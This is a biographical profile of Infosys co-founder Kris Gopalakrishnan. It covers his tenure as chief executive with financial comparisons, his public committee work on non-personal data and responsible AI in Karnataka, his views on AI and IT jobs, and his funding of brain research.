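# Kris Gopalakrishnan: Infosys co-founder, public adviser and funder of brain science

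## How did a physics student come to co-found and lead Infosys?

Senapathy "Kris" Gopalakrishnan was born in 1955 in Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of the southern Indian state of Kerala. In 1981 he and six other engineers founded the software company Infosys. He was its chief executive from 2007 to 2011 and left the company in 2014. Since then he has backed start-ups, chaired public bodies and, with his wife Sudha, become one of India's largest private funders of brain research.

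Infosys sells IT services. Its engineers write, run and maintain software for client companies, most of them in North America and Europe, so sales grow roughly with the number of engineers and the price of their time. At Infosys' *Q4 07 Press Conference* (2007), Gopalakrishnan said 74% of the revenue came from work billed by time and 26% from fixed-price projects. Staff in India and other offshore locations did about two-thirds of the work but brought in only half the revenue, because clients paid much less for each hour of it.

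Indian companies count money in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). Infosys (2011) reported revenue of Rs 27,501 crore for the year to March 2011, which is 275 billion rupees, or about $6 billion.

### From physics to a steel furnace

Gopalakrishnan went to government schools and first wanted to study medicine. He told Bhatt, in *How Kris Gopalakrishnan Divides Every ₹100 Between Wealth and Philanthropy*, that he applied only to the government medical college in his home city because his family could not pay the donations private colleges asked for. The college turned him down. He took a science degree at a government college instead, and in 1975 entered the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, one of the country's elite engineering schools, for an MSc in physics.

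The campus offered a course in FORTRAN, an early language for scientific programming. Gopalakrishnan told Tripathi, in *It's a war for talent at this moment*, that he "got hooked" without knowing much about where the field might lead. Changing subject also took some luck. He told Bhate (2006), in *Infosys comes first and all of us accept this*, that his was the first group of MSc students IIT Madras admitted to its MTech in computer science. He finished the MSc in 1977 and the MTech in 1979.

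He then turned down offers from larger employers to join Patni Computer Systems, a company of about 100 people in Bombay. He liked the mid-range computers it worked with and thought he could contribute more in a small team. Patni immediately sent him to the United States to build systems for thrift banks (savings institutions), but a banking crisis ended the project after six months and the team went home.

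His next job was process control for the state steel plant at Rourkela in eastern India. According to his IIT Madras alumni award citation, *Mr. Kris S. Gopalakrishnan*, he was responsible for the distributed control system of the plant's LD converter, a vessel in which a jet of oxygen turns molten iron into steel. The system needed a small computer at the furnace, where nobody could attend to it, so engineers had to load its operating system and then its programs over a link, and manage it remotely. Gopalakrishnan told Tripathi that the team delivered the system in mid-1981 and that the plant was still using it 12 or 13 years later.

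### Seven colleagues and no investors

The head of software at Patni was N. R. Narayana Murthy, who had already started one company that failed, selling software to Indian customers when India had hardly any computers. He told Brock and Kapoor (2020), in *Oral History of N.R. Narayana Murthy, part 2 of 2*, why he tried again. Cheap and powerful "superminicomputers" were reaching individual departments of American companies, which would need custom programs, while Indian colleges were turning out good engineers who had few jobs to go to. He put this to his young team, most of whom had a year or so of experience, and six of them left with him.

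The alumni citation calls Gopalakrishnan's decision an act of "supreme courage". He gave Bhatt a more modest explanation: he was at the start of his career and could go back to working for someone else if the company failed. Having six co-founders helped. His father's plumbing business also helped a little, because although it never grew, it had given him some confidence that a person could start something alone.

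India had no venture capital in 1981, and the banks, which did not understand software, would not lend working capital. The founders' families helped instead. Thought Economics puts the starting capital at $250, while other accounts put it at Rs 10,000. These are probably the same sum, converted at a much later exchange rate. Murthy recalled that it took three years and about fifty trips to Delhi to get a licence to import one computer.

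Infosys lacked equipment, so it sent its people to the client. The first customer sold a software package to American clothing and shoe companies, and the Infosys team rebuilt the package for larger machines. Gopalakrishnan helped design, develop and support systems for American consumer-goods companies, and he credits his MTech with letting him set the young company's technical direction. When the team wrote code in India, it sent the tapes by courier. The first data link came in 1989.

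From 1987 to 1994 he lived in Atlanta and worked at KSA/Infosys, a joint venture with the American KSA group. The career summary that Bhate printed lists him as the vice-president running its technical operations. He remembers the job more broadly, as building up Infosys' sales and marketing in the US, and says he learned from it that a company that sells through somebody else does not control its own revenue. In 1989 the founders received an offer of $1 million for the whole company and, he told Thought Economics, seriously discussed taking it.

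India's economic reforms of 1991 ended the computer licences. Infosys listed its shares in India in 1993, when it had about 300 employees. Gopalakrishnan returned in 1994 as deputy managing director, in charge of software services and technology. He became chief operating officer in April 2002, under chief executive Nandan Nilekani, and president and joint managing director in August 2006.

### Results as chief executive

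Nilekani told the board in late 2006 that he wanted to step down. Claude Smadja, who chaired the nominations committee, said at the April 2007 press conference that it had decided early on to look only inside Infosys and had then concentrated on Gopalakrishnan. The committee interviewed him at length and asked him to set out his views in writing. The process took six or seven months and involved all the independent directors. Gopalakrishnan said he would work on competitiveness and productivity, because rivals were competing with Infosys for both contracts and staff. He took over on 22 June 2007.

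The figures below come from Infosys' *Form 20-F* (2007) and *Form 20-F* (2011), the annual reports it files with the US securities regulator. Growth rates, margins and the staff numbers for 2008 to 2010 are calculated from them.

| Year to March | Revenue ($ million) | Growth | Operating margin | Staff at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 (before he took over) | 3,090 | 43.6% | 27.6% | 72,200 |
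| 2008 | 4,176 | 35.1% | 27.8% | 91,300 |
| 2009 | 4,663 | 11.7% | 29.5% | 104,900 |
| 2010 | 4,804 | 3.0% | 30.4% | 113,800 |
| 2011 | 6,041 | 25.7% | 29.4% | 130,800 |

So revenue did roughly double, growing 18% a year. Over the four years before, it had grown 42% a year, from $754 million to $3,090 million. (Infosys changed accounting standards between the two filings, which affects the margins more than revenue.) He was chief operating officer for all of that earlier period, so its faster growth isn't simply a predecessor's record to hold against him. And no company of this kind keeps growing at 42% a year for long. At that rate, with the same revenue per head, Infosys would have needed close to 300,000 people by 2011.

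Annual figures also make his tenure look slightly better than it was, because they leave out its last months. Infosys' *Form 6-K* (2007) reports revenue of $928 million for the three months to June 2007. Revenue in the same quarter of 2011, his last full one, was $1,671 million, according to Infosys' *Form 6-K* (2011). Revenue therefore grew 16% a year between those quarters. The operating margin in the 2011 quarter was 26%, down from 28% a year earlier.

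He was probably not responsible for much of the slowdown. Growth was 35% in his first year and collapsed only when the financial crisis reached Infosys' clients. In the year to March 2009 the company earned about 63% of its revenue in North America and 34% from financial firms, the region and the industry where the crisis began. Clients cut or delayed projects, pushed for lower prices and asked for longer to pay.

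Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest Indian rival, is a reasonable comparison because it sold similar services through the same crisis. TCS's *Annual Report 2006-07* (2007) gives revenue of $4.3 billion. Its *Annual Report 2010-11* (2011) gives Rs 37,325 crore, or about $8.2 billion at that year's average exchange rate. TCS's revenue therefore grew between 17% and 18% a year over those four years, almost exactly Infosys' pace. TCS grew faster in the final year, to March 2011, when its revenue rose 24% in rupees and Infosys' rose 21%.

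The rise in margin to 30% also needs qualifying, because some of it came from currency. Infosys earns mostly dollars and pays mostly rupees, so a weaker rupee raises its profits, and the average rate went from 40 rupees to the dollar in the year to March 2008 to about 47 in each of the next two years. The 27.8% margin in his first year, when the rupee was unusually strong, may be better evidence of good management.

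Gopalakrishnan and his board were responsible for two choices. One was to keep hiring. Infosys added 13,600 people, net of departures, in the year to March 2009 and 8,900 the next year, when revenue barely changed. The share of technical staff on paid client work, counting trainees, fell from 68.9% to 67.5%, which the company said hurt its profits. When demand recovered, revenue rose 26% while staff grew 15%, so the spare employees were presumably useful. But TCS recovered at least as fast, and despite the hiring through the slump, the share of Infosys employees leaving in a year rose from 13.4% to 17.0%.

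The other was to drop the bid for Axon, a British consulting firm with revenue of £204 million. In August 2008 Gopalakrishnan presented a cash offer of about £407 million, or 600 pence a share, 19% above the last closing price (Infosys, *Axon Press Meet*, 2008). A month later a rival bidder offered 650 pence. On 10 October Infosys announced that its board would not raise its offer (Infosys, 2008). Gopalakrishnan told Mishra, in *We're not into one-upmanship*, that the first offer was fair and that he saw no reason to revise it. Infosys also cut its revenue forecast that day, which he attributed to the crisis and to currencies falling against the dollar.

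HCL Technologies, another Indian company, bought Axon for £441 million. Rediff reported that Infosys came out Rs 18 crore ahead because Axon owed it a fee that more than covered the costs of the bid. If Infosys had won, adding all of Axon's revenue to the 2011 total, at about $1.60 to the pound and assuming Axon's revenue didn't grow, would have raised the four-year growth rate from 18% to just under 20%. That gain would have been worth having but would have left most of the slowdown in place. The estimate also ignores the price and the difficulty of absorbing a large acquisition during a banking crisis.

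In January 2011, his last year in the job, the Indian government gave him the Padma Bhushan, the country's third-highest civilian honour according to OIST's university profile, *Senapathy Gopalakrishnan*.

### The quarrel over founders at the top

On the night of 14 April 2011, hours before Infosys announced its annual results, T. V. Mohandas Pai e-mailed his resignation to Murthy. Pai was head of human resources, a former finance chief and a board member, and the most prominent executive who was not a founder. A month earlier he had complained to a reporter that the founders "have been dominating the management stream". Business Today's *Pai's exit shows up the faultlines at Infosys* went further, arguing that Infosys advertised its professionalism but was at heart a family firm, with the founders as the family. A KPMG consultant told the magazine that TCS and another competitor, Cognizant,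 were pulling ahead because their leadership was stable and focused.

Murthy, Nilekani and Gopalakrishnan had each served in turn as chief executive, and on 30 April 2011 Infosys named a fourth founder, S. D. Shibulal, to succeed Gopalakrishnan (Infosys, 2011). By then the founders owned only about 16% of the shares.

Murthy answered in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school journal. He said Infosys considered seniority only when candidates were equally competent, and that Pai had since taken back his statements. Asked about competitors' results, he replied that Infosys had forecast growth of 15% to 16% for the year and delivered nearly 26%. Gopalakrishnan responded briefly. According to Governance Now's *We have leadership to handle management transition* (2011), he told reporters that such changes were part of a corporation's growth. He also spoke to The Hindu of a "generational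 change" that would take time.

Pai had a personal stake, since former colleagues described him as openly ambitious for the top post, but the 2007 press conference partly supports his complaint. Nilekani said there that Gopalakrishnan and Shibulal had been on the team for 26 years and that he found it "due and fair that they get an opportunity", which is close to an argument for taking turns. When asked whether the committee had considered anyone else, Smadja named no other candidate. None of this means Gopalakrishnan was the wrong choice, and six months of questioning by independent directors was more than a formality, but the board never compared him with an outsider.

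### Vice-chairman and departure

Gopalakrishnan gave up the chief executive's post in August 2011 but stayed on as an executive, though some profiles date his retirement to that year. He became co-chairman on 21 August, a role Murthy described as keeping up the company's ties with customers, employees and investors. K. V. Kamath, a banker, became the first chairman from outside the founding group.

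The arrangement lasted less than two years. Infosys was falling behind its competitors, so on 1 June 2013 the board brought Murthy back as executive chairman and made Gopalakrishnan executive vice-chairman (Infosys, 2013). He was to look after key clients and wider industry issues, which fitted with his year as president of the Confederation of Indian Industry. He asked for a salary of one rupee a year. Pai, who had left the company, told Knowledge at Wharton that the poor results proved "only a merit-based model will work".

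On 12 June 2014 Infosys (2014) announced that Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the German software company SAP, would replace Shibulal. The board had chosen an outsider after a search that used international recruitment firms. Gopalakrishnan gave up his executive role on 14 June, about ten months before he would have reached the company's retirement age of 60. He remained non-executive vice-chairman until 10 October 2014, and that month he became chairman of Axilor Ventures, which backs start-ups.

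## What roles has he held outside Infosys, and what does he say about AI?

Gopalakrishnan began taking posts outside Infosys before he left the company. In 2013–14 he was president of the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), a national business association, and in January 2014 he co-chaired the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Since then he has mostly chaired boards and committees.

The table draws on *Senapathy (Kris) Gopalakrishnan*, an undated profile from the US Chamber of Commerce. "Unconfirmed" means the profile lists the post, but it is uncertain whether he still held it in late 2026.

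| Post | What the body does | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|
| President, CII | Represents Indian business | 2013–14, ended |
| Chairman, Axilor Ventures | Funds and advises new companies | From October 2014, unconfirmed |
| Chairman of the Council, Indian Institute of Science (IISc) | Governs a leading research university in Bengaluru | Unconfirmed |
| Chairman of the Board of Governors, IIIT Bangalore | Governs a university for information technology | Unconfirmed |
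| Chairman, Reserve Bank Innovation Hub | Promotes new financial technology for the central bank | Unconfirmed |
| Chairman of the governing board, National Mission on Cyber-Physical Systems | Has set up 24 technology hubs at the IITs and IISc | Unconfirmed |
| Chairman, Karnataka's Vision Group on IT | Advises the state government on its technology industry | In post, November 2026 |

In April 2025, the Karnataka High Court quashed a former IISc faculty member's caste-discrimination complaint against Gopalakrishnan and others, ruling it an abuse of process, NDTV reported.

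It is hard to attribute many results to the chairman of a supervisory board, but Gopalakrishnan's start-up fund and government committees have produced more that can be assessed.

### Backing start-ups

Axilor invests at the seed stage, when a company has founders and perhaps an early product but little revenue. It focuses on business software, wholesale trade, farming, health, finance and consumer technology. According to Inc42's *Axilor Ventures Sets Up $100 Mn Fund II*, the second fund has Rs 770 crore (about $100 million), nearly four times the size of the first. The median investment is $750,000, and Axilor can add $250,000 to keep a company going until its next funding round. Axilor planned to back 125 start-ups and to keep 30% of the money for further investment in companies from the first fund.

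Those plans are not quite consistent. Cheques of $750,000 for 125 companies would total about $94 million, but only $70 million is left after the 30%. Either many of the cheques are much smaller than the median, or Axilor will back fewer companies, perhaps 90. Axilor's *Helping founders build valuable companies* reported just over 60 portfolio companies across both funds in November 2025, which suggests it will back fewer, though the second fund may still have money to invest.

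Axilor also counts seven "$100Mn+" companies, roughly one in nine, and says over 75% of its start-ups raise further money. Both would be good results for a seed investor. But a high valuation doesn't mean the fund has received any money, and if the 75% includes start-ups whose further money came from Axilor itself, the figure partly reflects Axilor's own decisions.

### The data-sharing committee

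In September 2019 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed Gopalakrishnan to chair an expert committee on "non-personal data". The term covers data that never concerned a person, such as weather readings or output from sensors on factory machines, and personal records that have been anonymised by removing names and combining entries until no individual is recognisable.

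The committee thought such data should benefit India and its communities as well as the companies that collect it. Its first draft, in July 2020, proposed a way for companies to share data with other organisations, including competitors. When reporters asked about the wide access this gave the state, Gopalakrishnan said, according to The Quint, that companies would also have to share raw data with the government, which would act as a custodian or trustee.

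The US-India Business Council, a lobby group that represents Amazon, Facebook and Google, drafted a letter calling compulsory data sharing "anathema" to competition and "tantamount to confiscation of investors' assets", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The letter also opposed a requirement to store the data in India. The council's main argument was that companies had paid to collect and process the data, and would invest less if they had to hand the results to others.

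The strength of this argument depends on the data. A company that sends out cars to map every street would have less reason to do so if rivals got the map, but a taxi app records traffic speeds as a by-product of running its service. The committee consistently treated data collection as a by-product. It proposed that companies could charge for anonymising and transferring data but not for collecting them, since collection "may be considered as part of their business operations".

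Indian critics had other worries. The Centre for Internet and Society, a research group, argued that the government could hardly act as a neutral go-between because it is a major player in the data market, potentially with monopoly power. iSPIRT, a think tank close to the software industry, shared the committee's aims but found the draft "sound in premise but murky in detail".

The committee received more than 1,500 comments and issued a narrower version in December 2020, MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020). One of its examples, on road safety, shows how sharing would have worked:

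1. Companies above a certain size register as "data businesses" and disclose the names of the data fields they collect, though not the contents. A carmaker would disclose that its vehicles' sensors record the state of the road.
2. A "data trustee", which must be a government body or a non-profit, proposes a "high-value dataset" on road safety. A new regulator, the Non-Personal Data Authority, checks that the dataset would serve the public, that the trustee can manage it, and that enough community organisations want it.
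3. The trustee asks the carmaker for the data. If the carmaker refuses, the Authority decides.
4. Any organisation registered in India can then apply to use the dataset, but individuals can't. A start-up might use it to recommend safe routes with fewer bumps.

The new version made no recommendation on sharing between companies for business purposes, and it excluded trade secrets. This resolved much of the American complaint, but a competitor could still apply to the trustee for a dataset containing the carmaker's records.

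It also exempted companies that only process data for clients and named IT services firms among them, which spared companies like Infosys a lot of trouble. The exemption is reasonable in itself, since the data belong to the clients and the firms would still have had to share data they collected for their own business.

The revision did less for privacy. The committee accepted that combining several anonymised datasets can often re-identify people, and it proposed that companies tell customers about anonymisation and let them opt out. But Apar Gupta, head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told Media India Group that the new draft largely followed the old one. He wanted the ministry to disband the committee and leave the subject to the government's planned data protection regulator. The committee had considered using that regulator but preferred a separate body, because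 the regulator would concentrate on preventing harm and the new body on "unlocking value".

Mishra and Agarwal (2026), in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, object that the proposal gave "communities" a right to profit from data and a right to protection from harm without explaining which takes priority when they conflict. It was also unclear who would exercise these rights, since a community could be almost any group with common interests, even an online one. Mishra and Agarwal add that anonymised data can still expose a whole group, for example to profiling by religion or ethnicity. This problem looks the hardest to fix, and the opt-out would do little about it, because a group's profile hardly changes when one member withdraws.

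The proposal never became law. The committee delivered a final report in November 2021, which the ministry has not published, according to Panwar and Gaur (2025) in *Decoding Non-Personal Data and Its Governance*. The report still recommended a separate authority, although Panwar and Gaur also cite a Moneycontrol article in whose headline Gopalakrishnan accepts that the government could have just one. A parliamentary committee recommended a single regulator for personal and non-personal data. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covered only personal data, and as of May 2025 India had no law on non-personal data.

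Mishra and Agarwal see the committee's principles in several government policies. One of these, a draft policy on electronic commerce, dates from February 2019, seven months before the committee existed, so in that case the committee can only have repeated what officials already thought. Other programmes came later. In May 2022 the ministry published a draft framework for making non-personal datasets available to researchers and start-ups, Deccan Herald reported, and the government's AI mission plans a data-sharing platform for training Indian models. The committee may have helped these along, but the government was plainly interested in the idea before it appointed Gopalakrishnan.

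### Responsible AI in Karnataka

In 2026 the government of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, gave him a narrower role as chairman of a Committee on Responsible AI, which first met on 12 March. He already chaired the state's Vision Group. The committee is to write a policy for the state's own use of AI in areas such as welfare, health care, education, policing and recruitment. Rediff's *Karnataka Establishes Committee to Guide Ethical AI Use in Government* (2026) gives the fullest account of its mandate. Its central task is to sort AI systems by risk and decide what approvals and reviews the riskier ones need. It is also to propose rules on privacy, security and how departments buy AI. NDTV's *Karnataka Forms AI Committee For Ethical Use Of AI In Governance* also lists independent audits.

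At the first meeting members discussed which uses the state should prohibit or restrict:

- social scoring, in which a government rates citizens on their behaviour
- unlawful or disproportionate surveillance
- profiling that discriminates against people or excludes them
- high-stakes automated decisions without "meaningful human oversight"

A ban on social scoring would be fairly clear, but the others depend heavily on definitions. Unlawful surveillance is already illegal, so a new rule would matter only if it defined "disproportionate". An official who approves hundreds of automated welfare decisions a day is a human overseer of a sort, and the policy would have to specify whether that is enough.

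The committee's membership is a weakness. Deccan Herald lists all 13 posts. Besides Gopalakrishnan, two members work for IBM and one each for Accenture, Kyndryl, Wipro, the AI start-up Sarvam and the industry association Nasscom. The others are two state officials, the head of an AI centre, a partner at a commercial law firm and the director of IIIT Bangalore, whose board Gopalakrishnan has chaired. The industry members bring useful knowledge of how companies build and sell AI systems. But several of the companies sell technology to governments, and the committee's tasks include procurement rules and checks on vendors. Nobody on the list represents a civil liberties group or the people whose benefits an AI system might cut off.

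The committee had 60 days to deliver an interim report and 90 days to make its final recommendations. Counted from the first meeting, the deadlines fell on 11 May and 10 June 2026. No report appears to be public as of early December, so it isn't known what the committee recommended or whether it has finished. The state has gone ahead with other AI plans. In July the chief minister, D. K. Shivakumar, announced a government-sponsored AI university in Bengaluru, according to Hindustan Times' *Karnataka to set up 1st govt-driven AI varsity* (2026).

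Gopalakrishnan's own remarks in March were mostly about growth. He called AI "highly disruptive" and said that Karnataka could become the first Indian state with a comprehensive framework for responsible AI, which would improve public services, create jobs and strengthen innovation. He seems to see safeguards more as a condition for these benefits than as a limit on them. Neither these remarks nor his comments on AI in November mention catastrophic risk or loss of human control, so they give no evidence of his views on either.

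### Software jobs and outsourcing

At the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026, he said that programming was one of the first major activities AI had affected. He said engineers should now learn to review, debug and certify AI-written code, because it can contain errors, security holes and unintended entry points. Free Press Journal's *AI Impact On IT Jobs* reports his suggestion that recruiters show graduates an AI-written program and ask whether it is fit to deploy. He thinks reviewing code takes deeper knowledge than generating it.

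That is probably true, but it raises a problem he did not address. Engineers have usually gained this knowledge by writing a lot of routine code early in their careers. His co-founder Narayana Murthy told students in December that AI is increasingly taking over routine coding, testing and documentation, and that mass hiring of graduates may not return soon, according to Oneindia's *AI To Hit India's IT Fresher Jobs?* (2026). If companies hire few beginners, it isn't clear where the expert reviewers of the 2030s will come from. Testing is also close to the reviewing and debugging that Gopalakrishnan recommends, so AI may soon take over that work too.

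He also predicted that large companies would replace their established systems gradually, because new software has to work with the old, and somebody has to document it and train the staff. He expected outsourcing to last for the foreseeable future, because firms such as TCS, Wipro and Infosys have seen the way many different banks, insurers and hospitals work, which a client's own technology team has not.

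The prediction that replacement will be gradual seems right for now, but AI weakens some of the reasons for it. Murthy lists documentation among the tasks AI is taking over, and tools that can read an old program also make it cheaper to connect a new one to it. It is harder to speed up retraining thousands of employees or persuading a bank to risk its payment system. So replacement will probably still be gradual, but noticeably faster than in the past.

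Infosys' results so far support his view on outsourcing. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was Rs 49,244 crore, up 10.7% on a year earlier, and net profit rose 6.2% to Rs 7,823 crore. A business that AI was quickly making obsolete would not grow like that. Indian firms have also found new work in AI itself. *Indian IT industry wants to take on 'unglamorous' AI work* (Punit, 2026) describes their attempt to move into the less glamorous AI jobs at American companies.

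Still, this is weak evidence about the next five years. Contracts often run for several years, so revenue reacts late. Part of the growth may come from exchange rates, as some of the rise in margin did when Gopalakrishnan ran the company. Profit also grew more slowly than revenue, so the net margin fell from about 16.6% to 15.9%.

The larger problem is how these companies charge. To the extent that Infosys still bills by time, a tool that halves the hours a job takes will also cut its revenue by half unless the client orders more work. Clients could therefore keep outsourcing, as Gopalakrishnan expects, while the industry employs far fewer people, as Murthy's remarks suggest. Gopalakrishnan also has an interest in the more optimistic forecast, since he made his fortune from shares in Infosys, one of the companies he was defending.

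### More money for research

Five days before the summit, at the ceremony for the Infosys Prize, a set of annual science awards, he argued that Indian companies spend too little on research. He said in Business Standard's *Indian firms must step up acquisitions to boost innovation* (2026) that established firms spend less than 1%, presumably of revenue, and should spend 3%. He said India first built good technical universities, then raised its output of scientific papers, and now needs to turn laboratory results into products, which costs more and fails more often.

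He blamed profits for the companies' caution: "If you're very profitable, why take more risks?" A manager whose company is already growing gains little from a risky project and gets punished if it fails. He proposes that companies set aside a pool of money for start-ups, invest alongside venture capital funds, and buy the start-ups that succeed, as Google, Meta and Microsoft have done. The start-up's founders and early investors then bear most of the risk, and the large company pays a higher price for something that works.

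For a company of Infosys' size, raising spending from 1% to 3% of revenue would cost about Rs 985 crore more a quarter. Before any tax relief, that is an eighth of its latest profit, enough for shareholders to notice. Acquisitions are not an easy alternative, as Gopalakrishnan knows from 2008, when Infosys declined to outbid a rival for Axon. He would also benefit from more acquisitions, because a seed fund like Axilor makes much of its money when somebody buys the companies it has backed.

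He also wants more start-ups for them to buy. India has 4,500 "deep-tech" start-ups, which build products on new science or engineering, up from 450. He would like 45,000 within ten years, which requires growth of about 26% a year. He didn't say how long the previous tenfold rise took, so it is unclear whether growth would need to speed up. The number of start-ups is also a poor measure of his goal, since it would rise just as fast if most of them never sold a product. Higher-risk funding is the harder part of his plan, and he said this kind of research needs much more of it.

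## Why does he fund brain science, and how is the money given?

Since leaving Infosys, Gopalakrishnan has funded a lot of high-risk research himself. Most of it is on the brain, which is well outside his training in physics and computer science.

Gopalakrishnan told Pulakkat (2021), in *Set ambitious project goals*, that he wanted to keep busy without competing with Infosys. He had learned from the software industry that an emerging technology creates many new businesses for people who enter at the right time, and he chose the brain as the next such field. He also wanted to do work that would help a developing country.

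India's lower costs also attracted him. He told Krishnan (2016), in *By getting into brain research, we gain and so does the world*, that India could make research cheaper for everybody, as it had done with software. A professor he funds had told him that money that would pay for three research associates in the US had hired "six exceptional people" in India.

His other two reasons are that India is ageing and that the brain may suggest better computers. Both are easier to check.

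### Ageing and dementia

In 2019 he told Thought Economics that India would have 200 million people over 65 within 20 years, and that one in four of them would develop some neurological deficit. In 2021 he told Pulakkat that one in five or six people would develop a neurological disorder. He gave no source for either figure, and both include many conditions besides dementia.

Estimates for dementia alone are much lower. Bridgespan's *Building the Field of Neuroscience Research in India*, a profile by a consultancy that advises donors, cites an estimate that 4.1 million Indians had dementia in 2015, roughly 5% of people aged 60 and over. The number could reach 8 million by 2030. A later national survey, part of the Longitudinal Ageing Study in India, put the share at 7.4%, or about 8.8 million people, so India has probably already passed the 2030 forecast.

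Bridgespan cites a figure of more than 30 million people with neurological disorders, about 2% of India's population. That figure counts people of all ages who are ill now, whereas Gopalakrishnan was talking about how many will become ill at some point. Stroke figures allow a rough check of his estimate. Bridgespan reports about 1.8 million strokes a year in India, where around 10 million people die each year, so there is one stroke for every five or six deaths. The lifetime risk of stroke is lower than that because some people have several, but dementia, Parkinson's and other disorders add to the total. A lifetime risk of one in five or six for all neurological disorders therefore looks reasonable, and one in four is possible.

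Stroke accounts for a large part of that total, but the institute that gets most of his money mainly studies dementia. The dementia figures are a better measure of how much its work could matter, and they are large enough to support his case.

### Better computers

He told Krishnan that "the connection is computing" and that India needed ideas from brain research to keep its advantage in information technology. He told Bhatt that the brain is the most efficient computing system nature has created, and that he wants to use what scientists learn from it to compute more efficiently. The human brain runs on about 20 watts.

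He also told Krishnan that the scientists who created the digital computer thought the brain also worked with binary logic. This is partly true. John von Neumann's 1945 computer design drew on a model of nerve cells as logical switches, but Claude Shannon had already shown how to do logic with electrical relays, without using ideas from biology.

Neuroscience helped AI in its early decades. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in cats' visual system that respond to edges in one small part of the view, and other cells that seem to combine the first cells' signals. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an image-recognition program in 1980, and the networks that transformed computer vision in the 2010s have a similar structure. Wiesel later chaired the first scientific advisory board of Gopalakrishnan's brain institute, NDTV reported.

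Neuroscience's influence is much harder to find in recent AI. Today's language models are based on the transformer, which Google researchers designed in 2017 for translation, and most of the progress since has come from more computing power, more data and better training methods. Neuroscience may still produce a useful algorithm, but the last decade is weak evidence that it will.

The evidence is somewhat better for hardware. Neuromorphic computing means hardware or algorithms modelled on how nerve cells work, often to save energy. An ordinary chip spends much of its energy moving data between memory and processor, while nerve cells store and process information in the same place. IBM's NorthPole chip, described in 2023, also puts memory beside the processing units. On a standard image-recognition test, it was about 25 times as energy-efficient as a graphics chip made with a comparable manufacturing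 process. But developers still train the largest AI models on graphics chips and similar processors, so brain-inspired designs have so far had little effect on most of AI's electricity use.

### Half to invest, half to give

Pratithi, the family's investment office, tries to increase its wealth, while the Pratiksha Trust, a charity founded by Kris and Sudha Gopalakrishnan, pays for research. Kris told Bhatt that for every ₹100 the family generates in a year, ₹50 goes into growing the wealth and ₹50 into philanthropy.

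This can last because Pratithi keeps half of what it earns. If it held ₹1,000 crore and earned 10% a year, it would keep ₹50 crore and pass ₹50 crore to the Trust. The next year it would earn 10% on ₹1,050 crore, so the Trust would get ₹52.5 crore. Giving would grow by 5% a year, roughly in line with Indian inflation, and the capital would never run down.

The rule's weakness is that investment returns vary while researchers' salaries stay the same. In a year when the investments lose money, the Trust would get nothing under the rule and would have to draw on reserves. Gopalakrishnan did not explain what counts as money "generated", for example whether it includes gains on shares the family hasn't sold. He tries to stay out of investment decisions so that Pratithi can eventually run without him, but he told Bhatt that he is still involved and that the real test will come when he is gone.

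### What he has promised and paid

| Date | Recipient | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Centre for Brain Research (CBR), an autonomous institute at IISc that studies ageing and dementia | ₹225 crore over ten years, plus ₹30 crore for a building |
| 2014–16 | IIT Madras | Three distinguished chairs, ₹10 crore each |
| June 2015 | IISc | Three distinguished chairs, ₹10 crore each |
| March 2022 | Sudha Gopalakrishnan Brain Centre at IIT Madras, which images human brains at the level of cells | Amount unclear |
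| February 2023 | CBR | ₹450.27 crore over ten years, with support in perpetuity |
| March 2026 | IISc project on brain co-processors, devices that read brain activity, process it with AI and feed signals back | No amount announced |

Accounts of the 2014 gift differ because some include the building. The Trust announced ₹225 crore for the centre, and Bridgespan adds ₹30 crore for construction, for a total of ₹255 crore. Some accounts give ₹220 crore, which is probably rounded. Firstpost's *PM Modi inaugurates Centre for Brain Research* (2022) puts the cost of the centre at ₹280 crore, perhaps because building costs rose. The building's estimated cost had already reached ₹45 crore according to the Centre for Brain Research's *Annual Report 2018-19* (2019), and the Trust paid for all of it.

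The figures for the chairs are also consistent. IIT Madras' letter to alumni, *Nov 28 launch of “Prof. Mahabala Distinguished Chair in Computational Brain Research”*, gives ₹10 crore for each of the university's three chairs. Analytics India Magazine's *Kris Gopalakrishnan Says Brain Research Can Help India's Ageing Population* gives ₹60 crore, which is the total for all six chairs at the two universities. The magazine also mentions ₹6 crore for stem-cell research.

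The 2023 agreement, which IISc announced in *Pratiksha Trust Signs MoU with Indian Institute of Science* (2023), doubled the CBR's promised income from ₹22.5 crore a year to about ₹45 crore. Indian consumer prices rose by a little over half between the two agreements, so the real increase was closer to 30%. The Pratiksha Trust promised support in perpetuity but specified an amount only for the first ten years.

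Payments have grown much faster than the promises. In the year to March 2019, the Trust gave the CBR ₹9.5 crore for its activities and ₹5 crore for the building, well below the average rate it had promised. The centre spent only about half of that, so it probably could not have used much more. In the year to March 2026, the Trust gave ₹54 crore, according to the Centre for Brain Research's *CBR Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). That is nearly six times the 2018–19 sum for activities.

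Gopalakrishnan told Bridgespan he hoped his gift would "trigger other people to contribute", and to some extent it has. Outside grants to the CBR rose from about ₹0.2 crore in 2018–19 to ₹12.9 crore in 2025–26, including ₹7 crore from the Tata Education Trust for a study of ageing in Bengaluru. India Med Today's *IIT Madras distinguished alumnus Prem Watsa donates $5 M for brain research* reported that the Canadian company Fairfax Financial gave $5 million to the Sudha Gopalakrishnan Brain Centre at IIT Madras. But the Pratiksha Trust still provided 79% of the CBR's money in 2025–26, so the centre could not stay near its present size without the family.

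The known sums also differ widely between his reasons for giving. The CBR's two commitments total about ₹705 crore, against ₹60 crore for the chairs, which are mostly about computing. Including the money for the brain-imaging centre and the co-processor project would narrow the gap, but those amounts would have to be very large to close it.

### Was it India's largest gift to science?

The Centre for Brain Research's *CBR at a glance* calls his gift the largest by an individual for scientific research in India's history. Bridgespan has made the narrower claim that it was the largest private investment in neurological research.

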